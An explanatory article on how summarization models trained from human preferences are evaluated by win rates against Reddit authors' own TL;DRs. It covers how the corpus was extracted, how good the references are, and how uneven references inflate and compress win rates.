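# Reddit authors' own TL;DRs as the baseline for summarization win rates

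## What is compared, and how a win rate is computed

Researchers often train language models to produce the kind of output people pick as the better of two. Since 2020, many have tested such methods by having models summarize posts from Reddit, a large discussion site. Reddit users often end a long post with their own short summary, labeled "TL;DR" for "too long; didn't read". A model summarizes the same post, and a judge, either a person or another language model, decides which of the two summaries is better. The model's win rate is the share of posts on which the judge prefers its summary.

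*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), which made the test popular, reported a win rate of 61% for a model trained on preferences. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate the Reddit authors, reached 43%. Both figures depend on the baseline, which was the Reddit authors' own TL;DRs.

### Where the authors' summaries come from

Readers first used "TL;DR" to complain that something was needlessly long, and writers of long posts started adding their own summaries to forestall the complaint. Völske, Potthast and colleagues (2017), in *TL;DR*, noticed that this practice produces texts paired with summaries by the same person, which summarization research needs in bulk. The large English summarization collections of the time came almost entirely from news.

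They started with 286 million submissions (posts that open a discussion) and 1.6 billion comments from 2006 to 2016. They searched for the letters "tl" and "dr" with at most three characters between them, which left under six million texts. Because people spell the label in many ways, they checked examples of the 100 most common spellings by hand and kept the 33 that reliably introduced a summary. They then removed posts by bots, some of which write TL;DRs automatically, and split each remaining text at the label, using the part before it as the content and the part after it as the summary. To catch obvious errors, they required each post to have only one TL;DR and a summary shorter than the content. The content needed only two words and the summary only one.

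The extraction yielded about 1.7 million submissions and 2.4 million comments. One is about a plumber who closed up a bathroom wall with the family cat inside, and its TL;DR retells the whole story in a single line, with swearing. The team checked 1,000 random pairs and found 95% of them correct, which is good evidence that the extraction worked but weaker evidence about how well the Reddit authors summarized.

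Later sources give different sizes for the corpus. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Reddit Webis-TLDR-17* lists 3,848,330 posts, averaging 270 words of content and 28 of summary. Webis (2019), the research group behind the corpus, gives 3 million in its slides, and Stiennon and colleagues give about 3 million. The difference matters little for win rates because hardly anyone evaluates on the full corpus. Stiennon and colleagues filtered it to 123,169 posts, and later work mostly uses their selection.

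### How the models learn to summarize

The model under test is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that chooses actions, which here means choosing what to write. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes in detail the three stages its training usually has. First, researchers take a model already trained on large amounts of general text and train it further on Reddit posts and their authors' TL;DRs, so that it learns to predict each TL;DR piece by piece. This stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and it produces the SFT model. Next, people compare pairs of summaries of the same post, and researchers use their choices to train a reward model, which scores summaries so that the one people prefer tends to score higher. Finally, the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and is trained to write summaries that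 score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the SFT model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and the usual algorithm for the last stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

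Reddit authors' TL;DRs are used in both training and evaluation. The SFT model learns from roughly 117,000 of them, and the evaluation then compares the policy's summaries with other TL;DRs from the same source, the author references that the policy has to beat. A model that imitated the authors perfectly would win about half of its comparisons, because a judge could not tell its summaries from theirs.

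Author references are also used in the middle stage. According to Stiennon and colleagues' published counts, about 28,000 of their roughly 65,000 training comparisons were between an author reference and a model's summary. They also shifted the finished reward model's scores so that author references average zero. A policy trained on those scores has therefore learned indirectly from comparisons with author references, which are also the baseline in the test.

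### One comparison, step by step

An evaluation starts with a post that the policy did not see in training. Stiennon and colleagues held back about 5% of their posts for this purpose. They used 1,913 of these to choose between models during development and left them out of the final evaluation.

One of the posts they print, picked because it is short, comes from a dating advice forum. A 20-year-old man is about to go on his first real date, although he has had a girlfriend for three years. He met the woman at a festival a few days earlier. They will cycle half an hour to the beach, but the weather will not be good enough for swimming. He is excited, nervous and unsure what to bring or what to do there.

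The policy receives the forum's name, the title and the post, followed by the label "TL;DR:", and writes what comes next. Its win rate depends partly on temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words. Stiennon and colleagues set temperature to zero, so that the model always chose the most likely next piece of text. Rafailov and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 and found that at high temperatures the PPO model could fall to the level of a model with no summarization training.

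There are now several summaries of the beach post to choose from:

| Writer | What the summary conveys |
|---|---|
| The post's author | A first date after three years in a relationship, at the beach; he is terrified and asks what to bring and do |
| SFT model (6.7 billion parameters) | A date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago; he asks what to bring and what they should do |
| Policy after preference training (same size) | His first date ever is tomorrow, by bicycle to the beach; he wants tips on what to do and bring, is a little nervous and excited, and says thanks |

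The judge compares the preference-trained policy's summary with the Reddit author's TL;DR to determine the policy's win rate. The judge uses the SFT model's summary only in a separate comparison, which determines that model's own win rate.

The author's line is compact, but it states his fear more strongly than the post does, and a reader who has only that line might think he is dating again after a breakup. The policy's version makes clear that this is his first date and mentions the bicycles, but it is longer and uses a word to thank people. Stiennon and colleagues asked the paid labelers who compared summaries to judge mainly how well each summary represented the post, and to give less weight to brevity and style. Before seeing the post, each labeler wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, which brings out ambiguities like the one about the breakup. The labeler then read the post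 and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confidently.

Many later evaluations use a language model such as GPT-4 as the judge, giving it the post, the two summaries and written instructions. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), for instance, shuffles the order of the summaries in case the judge favors one position, and lets the judge answer "E" when it finds them equally good.

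### From single choices to a win rate

The same procedure runs over many posts, and the win rate is the average result. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0 and, by a common convention, a tie as one half:

win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of posts

Suppose the policy wins on 50 posts out of 100, loses on 30 and ties on 20. Its win rate is 60%, counting each tie as half a win. Leaving the ties out would give 62.5% (50 wins in 80), and counting them as losses would give 50%. If the judge has to pick a winner every time, there are no ties to count, and close calls are recorded as wins or losses.

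Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give the definition in a more general form. Take a post x from the collection, a summary y from the policy and a summary y′ from the opponent, meaning whatever the policy has to beat. Then

win rate = average over x, y and y′ of P(the judge prefers y to y′, given x)

When the opponent is the set of Reddit authors' own TL;DRs, y′ is one fixed summary for each post. Zhang and Ranganath also prove that only measures in this family both rise when the judge becomes more likely to prefer the model's output and weight every post and output by how often it occurs. The family includes variants that first stretch or compress the preference probabilities. Every measure in it is relative to an opponent, so reporting a 60% win rate is incomplete without specifying the opponent.

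### Turning a win rate into a difference in strength

Percentages are awkward to combine. If A beats B on 60% of posts and B beats C on 70%, no simple addition tells how A would do against C. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, offers an answer by giving each competitor a single number for its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

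The win rate depends only on the difference a − b, so adding the same amount to both strengths doesn't change it, and equal strengths give 50%. The difference is the natural logarithm of the odds of winning. For example, a 60% win rate means odds of 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, so the difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 1.5, about 0.41.

Strength differences add up along a chain of comparisons, so the odds multiply. Zhang and Ranganath work through the case just mentioned, where A has odds of 1.5 against B and B has odds of about 2.33 against C. The product is 3.5, so A should beat C about 78% of the time. This prediction is valid only if the model holds. Real judges can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no set of strengths can reproduce that.

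Reward models usually apply the same formula to individual summaries. The two summaries' scores replace a and b, and training adjusts the scores until the formula fits the choices people made.

### Why the authors became the usual opponent

Papers use the Reddit authors' TL;DRs as the baseline in large part to save money. Every post in the collection already has one, so nobody has to pay writers for summaries to compare against. Papers that use the same posts also share the same references, which keeps one side of the comparison fixed.

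Using the Reddit authors' TL;DRs as the baseline also spares researchers from running a second model. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a widely used software library for this kind of training, describes a tool that computes a win rate against either the policy's starting version or another model. Researchers then have to run that baseline model as well, and two teams with different starting models compare against different baselines.

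Huang and colleagues point out that summarization is an attractive task because summaries are short and bad ones tend to fail in recognizable ways, by getting facts wrong, omitting something important or making things up. Short texts also make training cheaper. Stiennon and colleagues chose Reddit over a popular collection of news articles partly because simple copying works too well on news. Their labelers preferred the first three sentences of an article to its reference summary, whereas copying did poorly on Reddit posts.

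Researchers have continued this practice with newer models. In Huang and colleagues' work, the best model beat the author-written TL;DRs nearly 80% of the time, with GPT-3.5 as judge. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) still uses the original TL;DR as the baseline, with GPT-4 as judge.

A win rate of nearly 80% means that the judge preferred the model's summary to the Reddit user's own TL;DR in nearly 80% of comparisons. This does not by itself show that the model summarizes better than people do. Reddit users wrote the TL;DRs for other Reddit users, without expecting them to be compared with other summaries. When OpenAI announced its 2020 results, it said that its models beat these references but had probably not reached human level, because the references were not the best summaries people could write. What a win rate shows depends first on how good the references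 are.

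## How good the authors' summaries are

Völske and colleagues noticed that some Reddit users summarize their post in the TL;DR, while others ask a question, request help, or pass judgment on what they have described. Hugging Face lists this mixture among the corpus's known limitations.

One post in the corpus is about a travel coffee kit. The writer has a small kettle and a hand-operated coffee press, and wants a grinder that fits inside the press so that everything stacks. In the TL;DR, the writer asks which grinder would fit. That is enough for other coffee drinkers on Reddit to answer, but someone who read only the TL;DR would not learn that the writer is packing for a trip.

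Völske and colleagues used simple tests to estimate how common each kind is. They counted a TL;DR as a true summary if it shared a noun phrase with the post, and about 966,000 of roughly 4 million pairs passed. They call this a lower bound, because a good summary can reword everything. The test also lets in lines that are not summaries, probably including the one about the grinder. To find questions, they looked for a question mark and one of 21 question words, which gave about 79,000 pairs, or 2%. The share of questions is probably higher among the posts used for win rates, since most of those come from forums where people ask for advice.

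A TL;DR that includes a question can still be a good summary. Stiennon and colleagues told their labelers that a good summary serves the same purpose as the post, so a summary of a request for advice should include the request. But a TL;DR that consists only of the question leaves out the situation behind it.

### Writing for readers who can see the post

Even authors who mean to summarize are writing for a different reader from the one in the test. Reddit shows the title and post on the same page as the TL;DR, so an author can leave out what the title and post already supply. The author also knows parts of the story that aren't in the post. Stiennon and colleagues, by contrast, judged a summary by how faithfully it conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary. *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (2022) likewise says of found summaries in general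 that people write them for particular goals and audiences, and that nobody guarantees their quality. Researchers who commission new summaries can at least tell the writers who the reader is.

In *MentSum*, Sotudeh, Goharian and Young (2022) collected 24,119 posts with TL;DRs from 43 Reddit forums on mental health. They found that some TL;DRs left out information from the post and some added to it. One author mentioned an anxiety diagnosis in the TL;DR but left out two others, which a model's summary of the same post included. Another wrote that holding everything in was making things worse for everyone around them, which the post implied but did not state.

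Sotudeh and colleagues count that second line in the author's favor because it makes an important point that the model missed. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers would have had to mark it down. Their instructions cap a summary's accuracy score at 5 out of 7 if it adds anything, however small, that the post does not mention, and a substantial addition lowers the score to 4.

One of the author-written reference TL;DRs printed in the paper got a 4 for accuracy. In the post, an 18-year-old has been out with a girl three times and can't tell whether she sees it as a relationship. In his TL;DR, he writes that their feelings were obviously mutual and that they took it slow because of exams. The post mentions exams only in passing, and it describes an attempted kiss that ended on her cheek. He may well be right on both counts, but a labeler who has only the post can't know that.

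### When the extracted text is not a TL;DR

Some author references are not summaries, because the extraction software made a mistake. Parker, Sokolov and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Specific Fine-tuning of Denoising Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Natural Language Summarization*, rebuilt the extraction and looked at where it fails. A search for "tl" and "dr" with up to three characters between them also matches ordinary prose, such as "abruptly dropped", so they allowed at most one character. Völske and colleagues' list of accepted spellings already excludes this error, but Sotudeh and colleagues went back to allowing up to three characters.

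Other errors occur when authors put their TL;DR at the top, because software that takes everything after the label as the summary then returns most of the post. Requiring the summary to be shorter than the content catches only some of these cases. In the published corpus, the median TL;DR of a submission has 22 words and the longest has 3,526. If the 5% error rate from Völske and colleagues' hand check holds throughout the corpus, about 200,000 of the 4 million pairs are wrong.

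Parker and colleagues also found that the format and quality of TL;DRs differ greatly between forums, and for this reason they advise against training a summarizer on Reddit data alone. Forum rules are one source of the difference. *Abstractive Summarization of Reddit Posts with Multi-level Memory Networks* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2018) uses posts from r/tifu, a forum where people tell stories about their own blunders, because its rules require every post to end with a TL;DR that describes the blunder and its consequences. Moderators remove posts that break the rules, so authors there have a reason to write a real summary.

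### What the 2020 filter removed and what it left in

Most win rates are measured on Stiennon and colleagues' selection, which is cleaner than the whole corpus. They first filtered the posts, deleting nearly 20,000 exact duplicates, extracting the TL;DRs again with their own rules and dropping all comments. They kept only posts from 29 forums that a general reader can follow, and removed those whose titles began with "Edit" or "Update", since these usually continue an earlier post. They also removed posts on certain topics, such as suicide, and posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). This left 287,790 of about 3 million posts.

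They then removed TL;DRs that began with "Edit", "Update" or "P.S.", contained too much profanity, or were shorter than 24 tokens or longer than 48. This cut the collection by more than half, to 123,169 posts.

The researchers set the length limits mainly to make comparisons fairer. The trained policies tended to write close to the upper limit, so the researchers wanted author references of similar length. The limits also improved quality, since TL;DRs under 16 tokens were usually poor. Stiennon and colleagues later scored the discarded TL;DRs with their reward model and found that they scored more than 0.5 nats lower on average. Bradley–Terry strengths are measured in nats, so a gap of 0.5 means odds of about 1.6 to 1, or a 62% chance, that a judge prefers the better summary. Some of that gap may reflect length, because the reward model tends to score longer summaries higher.

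None of these rules compares a TL;DR with its post, so a 30-token line passes even if it misses the point, adds facts or only asks a question. The data still includes the young man's line about mutual feelings and the line about the beach date that could suggest a recent breakup. The filter also discards some good summaries. It removes the one about the cat behind the bathroom wall because that summary belongs to a comment.

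The selection also covers a narrower range of subjects than the corpus. About two thirds of the posts are about relationships, and more than half come from r/relationships alone. Ratings of the authors' TL;DRs therefore mostly reflect how well people summarize their own romantic and family problems.

### How people rated them

Stiennon and colleagues had labelers rate summaries from 1 to 7 for accuracy, coverage of the important points, coherence and overall quality. An overall 4 means an acceptable summary with a lot of room for improvement, and a 7 means an excellent one. Labelers gave an overall 7 to 23% of the Reddit authors' summaries, 20% of those from the SFT model with 6.7 billion parameters, and 45% of those from the policy of the same size trained on human preferences.

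Labelers therefore rated more than three quarters of the author references below excellent. Excellent is a strict standard, and this share doesn't show how many were bad. The near tie with the SFT model is unsurprising, since that model was trained to imitate these authors.

The paper prints full ratings for three posts, and the overall scores show how much the result varies from post to post:

| Post | Author reference | SFT model | Preference-trained policy | First two sentences of the post |
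|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot to give the boss a work schedule | 6 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Unsure whether three dates make a relationship | 6 | 2 | 7 | 1 |
| Boyfriend neglects everything for a video game | 7 | 7 | 7 | 2 |

The author wrote the best summary of the first post. The SFT model got a fact wrong, reporting a shift in the wrong week when the author had been left off the schedule.

A year earlier, other researchers had asked crowd workers about author TL;DRs and got more favorable results. *Towards Summarization for Social Media* (Syed, Völske and colleagues, 2019) reports the results of the TL;DR Challenge, a summarization competition based on the Reddit corpus. Three teams entered five systems. For 100 random test posts, three workers each judged whether a summary captured the main point and whether it was well written, without comparing it to the others. In a separate task, workers saw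 all the summaries of a post in random order, including the author's, scored each from "very bad" to "very good" and explained every score. The organizers read all 2,100 explanations and sorted the complaints.

| Writer | Captures the main point | Well written | Explanations with no major complaint (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit authors | 90% | 85% | 178 |
| tldr-bottom-up | 73% | 71% | 137 |
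| transf-seq2seq | 69% | 95% | 128 |
| pseudo-self-attn | 53% | 90% | 83 |

The authors' summaries were clearly better on content, but two of the systems wrote cleaner English. When workers saw the summaries side by side, the authors' lead shrank, and Syed and colleagues rank the authors joint first with tldr-bottom-up. The most common complaint about the authors' summaries, in 69 of the 300 explanations, was missing context, which means they gave no background, missed the main information or reported only side issues. Wrong facts came up in only 11.

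The 90% and 23% figures for the same kind of text are compatible because they measure different things. The crowd workers had three grades and gave the top one to any summary that included the main point. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers had seven grades, detailed instructions and training, and saved the top grade for summaries they could hardly improve. Together, the results suggest that most authors get their main point across and a minority write very good summaries.

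Sotudeh and colleagues ran a blind comparison with a stronger system, BART, a 2019 language model that they trained to imitate the author-written summaries in their mental health collection. Annotators saw both summaries for 100 posts and preferred BART's on 59% of them and the author's on 41%. BART also scored higher on separate five-point scales, with 4.60 against 4.28 for fluency, 3.65 against 3.46 for information and 3.51 against 3.15 for conciseness.

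These results are weaker than they look, because 59% of 100 posts is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 50% to 69%, and the annotators often disagreed about the scores. The reasons they gave for their preferences are more useful. They cited information as the deciding factor 81% of the time when they preferred the author's TL;DR and 64% of the time when they preferred BART's. The Reddit authors' grammar mistakes and wordiness counted against them, and a few of their TL;DRs were gibberish. Sotudeh and colleagues add that people who write in distress may not summarize at their best. This applies less to Stiennon and colleagues' posts, although many of those are about breakups and quarrels.

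### What reward models make of them

Reward models provide less direct evidence of the summaries' quality. Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs on pairs in which one summary should be better. The larger model scored the author's reference above the post's first three sentences in 56.4% of cases, and above three random sentences from the post, kept in their original order, in 59.5%. It scored a post's real title above a random one in 98.5% of cases.

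There are good reasons to doubt this result, which comes from a model's preferences and would make the authors' TL;DRs barely better than copying at random. The reference won 73.8% of the time against the first two sentences, so adding one more copied sentence cut its lead drastically. Three sentences of a Reddit post are often longer than any TL;DR that passed the filter, and the reward model's preference for longer summaries would favor them. Even in a much easier comparison, the reward model preferred a title to the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time.

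People saw a much larger difference. In the table of three rated posts, they scored the opening two sentences between 1 and 3, far below the author references. Kim and colleagues' analysis of r/tifu helps explain why. News writers put the key facts first, but the wording that Reddit authors reuse in their TL;DRs comes from all over the post, so its opening is a poor summary. The reward model's near tie probably reflects the reward model more than the quality of the authors' summaries.

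Reward-model scores are more useful for showing how much individual authors' TL;DRs can differ in quality. Huang and colleagues print several posts with the author's TL;DR, the models' summaries and the score that a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave each one. As in Stiennon and colleagues' work, the average score for authors' TL;DRs is zero.

In one post, a 22-year-old who has been with his girlfriend for five years has fallen for a friend. He has confessed, the couple are spending a week apart, and he wants the feelings to stop. His TL;DR, which begins "long relationship; fell in love with an other person; admitted it" and ends with his wish for it to disappear, scores −1.66. The one-billion-parameter PPO policy's summary scores 2.87. It covers the five years, the new feelings, how lost he is, and his question about what to do. The author's TL;DR is terse and somewhat cryptic, and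 it leaves out his question, but it includes the confession, which the policy's summary omits.

In the other post, a mother turns up her television while exercising and wakes the writer, who pays rent and always uses headphones. The writer retaliates by playing "Gangnam Style" on repeat with the bass turned up, and she shuts off the internet. The author's TL;DR scores 1.34 and the same policy's summary 1.33, though a careful human judge would probably not rate them as equal. The author's TL;DR is lively and accurate but leaves out the internet shutoff. The policy's summary wrongly attributes the noise that shook the walls to the mother, when it was the writer's music.

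Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the policy should win about 99% of the time with the first pair of scores and about half the time with the second, so a win rate averages over comparisons of very unequal difficulty. The 99% is not a reliable estimate, because Huang and colleagues found that their reward models' confidence did not match their accuracy well. The reference summaries for two other posts score 0.11 and 2.43, so the four reference scores span more than 4 points. Scores for different posts are only roughly comparable, because the reward model learned from pairs of summaries of the same post.

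### The same faults in news summaries

Using existing summaries as references causes similar problems outside Reddit. The CNN/DailyMail dataset, a standard test for news summarization, uses the "highlights" that the two news sites print with their articles as reference summaries. When Stiennon and colleagues' labelers rated these highlights below the articles' first three sentences, the researchers suspected an error and checked a sample of 143 cases themselves.

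In 20 of the 143, the labelers had rated the copied sentences higher than the highlights by at least 3 points out of 7. They had rated the highlights higher by a similar margin in only 7. Of the 20 highlights rated much lower, 13 omitted a key point of the article and 10 added information that was not in it, so at least 3 did both. The researchers concluded that the labelers had judged reasonably.

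The likely cause is again that the summaries were written for different readers. Editors often write highlights for people who have already seen the headline, which the dataset leaves out. One article is about a Dutch technology company that hired pole-dancing robots to draw visitors to an event in London. A reader of its highlights learns that the robots are made of old car parts and that an artist first made them for another show, but learns nothing about the company, the event or the dancing. A labeler gave this reference 3 out of 7 overall.

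Length also contributed to the highlights' poor average. The copied sentences were about 50% longer and scored 6.23 on average, while the highlights scored 5.54. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the copied sentences would have scored 5.68 at equal length, which removes most of the gap. Without the 20 faulty ones, the highlights' relative score would still have been about half a point higher.

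The number of faults researchers find in such collections depends heavily on how they look for them. *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) cites earlier work in which simple automatic rules flagged about 4% of CNN/DailyMail samples as faulty. The survey's own team read 743 reference summaries of scientific papers and found problems in more than 60%. Many were minor, but in over 15% of the summaries they affected at least half of the text. The percentages are not directly comparable because the collections differ, but automatic rules like those in the 2020 Reddit filter cannot detect errors about the post in a fluent summary of the right length. Stiennon and colleagues audited the news references, but their paper includes no similar audit of the Reddit references.

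## What uneven references do to the win rate

A policy can score well above 50% without summarizing any better than a careful Reddit author if enough of the reference TL;DRs are careless. The following example shows how, with invented numbers.

Suppose that 30% of the authors dashed off their TL;DRs and the other 70% took care. Policy A writes as well as the careful authors, so the judge prefers its summary to theirs half the time. Against the careless authors it wins 90% of the time. Its win rate over all the posts is

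0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 90% = 35% + 27% = 62%

Policy A only equals the careful authors, so the 12 points by which its 62% win rate exceeds 50% come entirely from the careless ones. Someone who saw only the 62% might wrongly conclude that the policy summarizes better than people do. The same policy would score 54% if 10% of the authors were careless and 70% if half were.

Policy B, the better policy, beats careful authors 60% of the time and careless ones 93% of the time, for a win rate of about 70% overall. Its lead over policy A is 10 points against careful authors but only 8 over all the posts, because A already beats careless authors 90% of the time, which leaves B little room to do better there. Careless references therefore raise both win rates and shrink the gap between them.

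Changing the win rate formula would not avoid this. Zhang and Ranganath require any sound measure's score against a mixture of opponents to equal the weighted average of its scores against each one. The example combines the two groups of authors in the same way.

### Where the scale runs out

In Bradley–Terry terms, B's odds of winning are 1.5 times A's against both groups of authors. Now take a much stronger Policy C, which beats careful authors 90% of the time, and a Policy D that improves on C by the same factor:

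| Policy (invented) | Against careful authors | Against careless authors | Overall win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 62% |
| B | 60% | 93.1% | 69.9% |
| C | 90% | 98.8% | 92.6% |
| D | 93.1% | 99.2% | 94.9% |

In a direct comparison, B would beat A on 60% of posts, and D would beat C equally often. But against the Reddit authors, B's win rate is 8 points higher than A's, while D's is only 2.3 points higher than C's. D's lead would be only 3.1 points even if every author were careful, because no win rate can exceed 100%. Careless authors shrink it further by pushing both win rates closer to that limit.

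Converting the percentages back to odds recovers most of the difference between C and D, but it can't make the measurement more precise. With 1,000 posts, the standard error of the gap is about 2 points between A and B and about 1 point between C and D. B's lead over A is almost four times its standard error, while D's lead over C is only about twice its standard error.

Precision falls because a post on which both policies beat the author does not help separate them. If the judge's verdicts on the two policies were independent, A and B would get different results on half of the careful authors' posts but only 16% of the careless authors' posts. C and D would get different results on 2% of the careless authors' posts.

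Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured this waste on 750 general requests to chatbots. They used each of 22 models in turn as the fixed opponent and compared the resulting ranking with one based on all possible pairings. Mid-strength opponents gave the most accurate rankings, and very strong or very weak ones gave the least accurate. The strongest model, o3, beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 requests. With o3 as the opponent, a pair of models got different verdicts on only 45% of requests on average, compared with 61% with o3 Mini, the best opponent.

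They also calculated that a test needs about 1,000 requests with o3 Mini as the opponent, and 1,372 with o3, for an 80% chance of detecting a small difference, where one model does better on 55% of the requests that separate the two. *Language Model Council* (2024) reports the same problem with a weak opponent, which inflated the other models' scores and made the best ones hard to tell apart. Reddit authors are a more mixed opponent than any single model, but as policies improve, fewer of the authors' TL;DRs can separate two good policies.

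### What a score of 50% means

An SFT model that imitated the Reddit authors perfectly would score exactly 50% if it picked each word with the same probability as they would and ties counted as half. With the invented numbers, 70% of its summaries are careful and win 62% of their comparisons, as Policy A's do. The other 30% are careless, because the model imitates that too, and win only 22%, which brings the average to 50%. A score above 50% therefore means that the policy does better than the mix of careful and careless authors it was trained to imitate.

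A policy can reach a win rate like Policy A's 62% while writing only summaries that a Reddit author could have written. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that a model that keeps only the best share w of its outputs has a win rate of 1 − w/2 against its unfiltered self. A model that imitated Reddit authors but discarded its worst 30% of summaries would therefore score 65%. This is slightly higher than Policy A's 62% because the formula assumes a judge who always picks the better summary. A model that writes n summaries and keeps the best one can reach at most n/(n + 1), or 67% with two tries and 80% with four.

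Stiennon and colleagues tried this kind of selection by having an SFT model write many summaries of a post and keeping the one their reward model scored highest. At the same average reward, labelers found these summaries about as good as those of the PPO policies. Much of the gain from preference training may therefore come from better selection among summaries the SFT model could already write.

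An SFT model's win rate can also move away from 50% if the model always picks the most likely next word, as it did in Stiennon and colleagues' final evaluations. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, explain why with a model of several experts who answer the same questions. A perfect imitator that samples at random performs at the experts' average, so it can't beat the best of them. An imitator that always picks the most likely answer in effect takes a majority vote of the experts, which removes mistakes that only a few of them make.

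The researchers tested the idea by training models to predict moves in human chess games. A model trained only on players rated up to 1000 played at about 1500 when it nearly always chose the move it rated most likely. Most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, which is consistent with the vote removing individual blunders. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and the researchers found that the method needs varied training data.

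Careless TL;DRs often have different faults, so an SFT model that picks the most likely wording can avoid many of them and get a win rate above 50%. It will still copy a fault that most authors share, such as leaving out what the title already says. It also only approximates the most likely summary, because choosing the most likely word at every step does not always produce it.

A real SFT model also makes its own mistakes, which can push its win rate below 50%. Stiennon and colleagues point out that its training does not distinguish inventing a fact from harmlessly choosing one synonym over another. The model also has to continue from its own earlier words when it writes, and those words may look unlike anything in its training data.

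### What the 61% and 43% support

Stiennon and colleagues' policy with 1.3 billion parameters had a win rate of 61%. The much larger SFT model won only 43% of the time against the TL;DRs it was trained to imitate, even though it always chose the most likely words.

The result supports the claim that, in the labelers' judgment, the smaller policy wrote better summaries than the SFT model. Under the Bradley–Terry model, scores of 61% and 43% against the same opponent imply that the policy would win about 67% of direct comparisons. The result also shows that the labelers preferred the policy's summaries to most of the authors' TL;DRs, partly because the policy's summaries were longer.

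The result doesn't show that the policy summarizes better than a person who is trying to write a good summary, since no such person took part. If the invented proportions were right, the policy's win rate would fall from 61% to 49% against careful authors, and the SFT model's from 43% to 28%. The policy would still be far ahead of the SFT model, but no better than a careful Reddit user. The real proportions are unknown, so these figures show only that a policy no better than a careful author could have a 61% win rate.

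Readers of *Learning to Summarize with Human Feedback* (2020) noticed the problem at once. In an online discussion, Rohin Shah wrote that the policy need not be superhuman, because the references vary in quality. Another commenter, nostalgebraist, had a separate concern: the final summaries were apparently judged by the same labelers whose choices had trained the policy. Those labelers should like its summaries more than those of a model that wasn't trained on their preferences.

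A win over the references can mean little. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, labelers preferred the trained models to the human-written references, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the text. That result may partly reflect some labelers' habit of treating copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The 2020 team trained its labelers much more closely, and copying did poorly on Reddit posts in its evaluation.

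*Learning to summarize with human feedback*, OpenAI's announcement of its results, reports an experiment with policies trained to different degrees against a reward model. The best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of author references. If that prediction were right, they should have beaten almost every reference, but even OpenAI's larger policy won only 70% of its comparisons. The policies were trained to raise this score, so it is probably too high for the quality of their summaries.

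Stiennon and colleagues claimed only that their policies were superior to "the human demonstrations used in the dataset", which is what they had measured. The poor quality of some references was also part of their argument for human feedback. A model trained by imitation learns to reproduce bad examples along with good ones, whereas people can recognize a better summary even if nobody has written one for the model to copy. If that argument is right, a model trained on human feedback should beat flawed references.

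They could have tested the argument more severely if they had paid the labelers to spend the same amount of time writing good summaries, and then trained an SFT model on those. They said this would have been prohibitively expensive, since the comparisons alone had taken thousands of hours. The 18-point gap is therefore between learning from preferences and imitating Reddit authors. It could be smaller, or even reversed, if the SFT model had better writers to imitate.

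Training examples can make a large difference to the win rate. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models by SFT and then DPO, using either Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons or summaries that one language model wrote and another ranked. They measured win rates against the summary that labelers had preferred in a pair, which was not always the Reddit author's. Llama-3.1-8B's highest win rate was 59% with the human data and 72% with the synthetic data.

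Another of their models, Qwen-2.5-7B, scored 41% before any training. Its win rate fell to 20% after training on 230 human examples and rose to 53% after 12,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small training set damages a skill the model already has, and that improving the skill takes more data. The result also fits the meaning of 50%, since the SFT stage taught the model to imitate chosen summaries and the test compared its summaries with chosen ones. However, a language model judged all these comparisons and may have rated the synthetic style higher than people would.

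### Whether a common opponent keeps the order

Researchers often care less about the level of a win rate than about which method comes out ahead, and for that purpose uneven references do less harm. Suppose a policy has strength a and the reference for post i has strength rᵢ. Under the Bradley–Terry model,

win rate = average over posts of 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − rᵢ)))

Every term rises with a, whether the reference is good or bad, so the stronger of two policies has the higher expected win rate no matter how many Reddit authors wrote careless TL;DRs. Huang and colleagues compare policies this way when they report that their 2.8B and 6.9B parameter models outperform OpenAI's released 1.3B model.

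The argument depends on judges following the Bradley–Terry model. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared 20 models on general requests and found that their ranking changed with the choice of fixed opponent. In tests on groups of three models, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences contradicted each other on 4% to 8% of requests, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's on 21% to 23%. These contradictions mostly averaged out. When GPT-4-Turbo judged every pair in both orders, the overall results contained no cycle in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A.

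*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) found another departure from the model, which predicts that the rate of inconsistent judgments falls steeply as the number of ranked items grows. With language model judges, the rate stayed about the same. A large difference between two win rates probably still ranks the summarizers correctly, but a difference of a point or two may depend on what their summaries were compared against.

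The order can also change when the judge follows the Bradley–Terry model perfectly on every post. The formula above gives each policy a single strength, but a real policy may be better at some kinds of post than others. Zhang and Ranganath prove that under the Bradley–Terry model the best possible policy is the same whatever the opponent. Most papers compare imperfect policies, and the proof does not cover the order of those.

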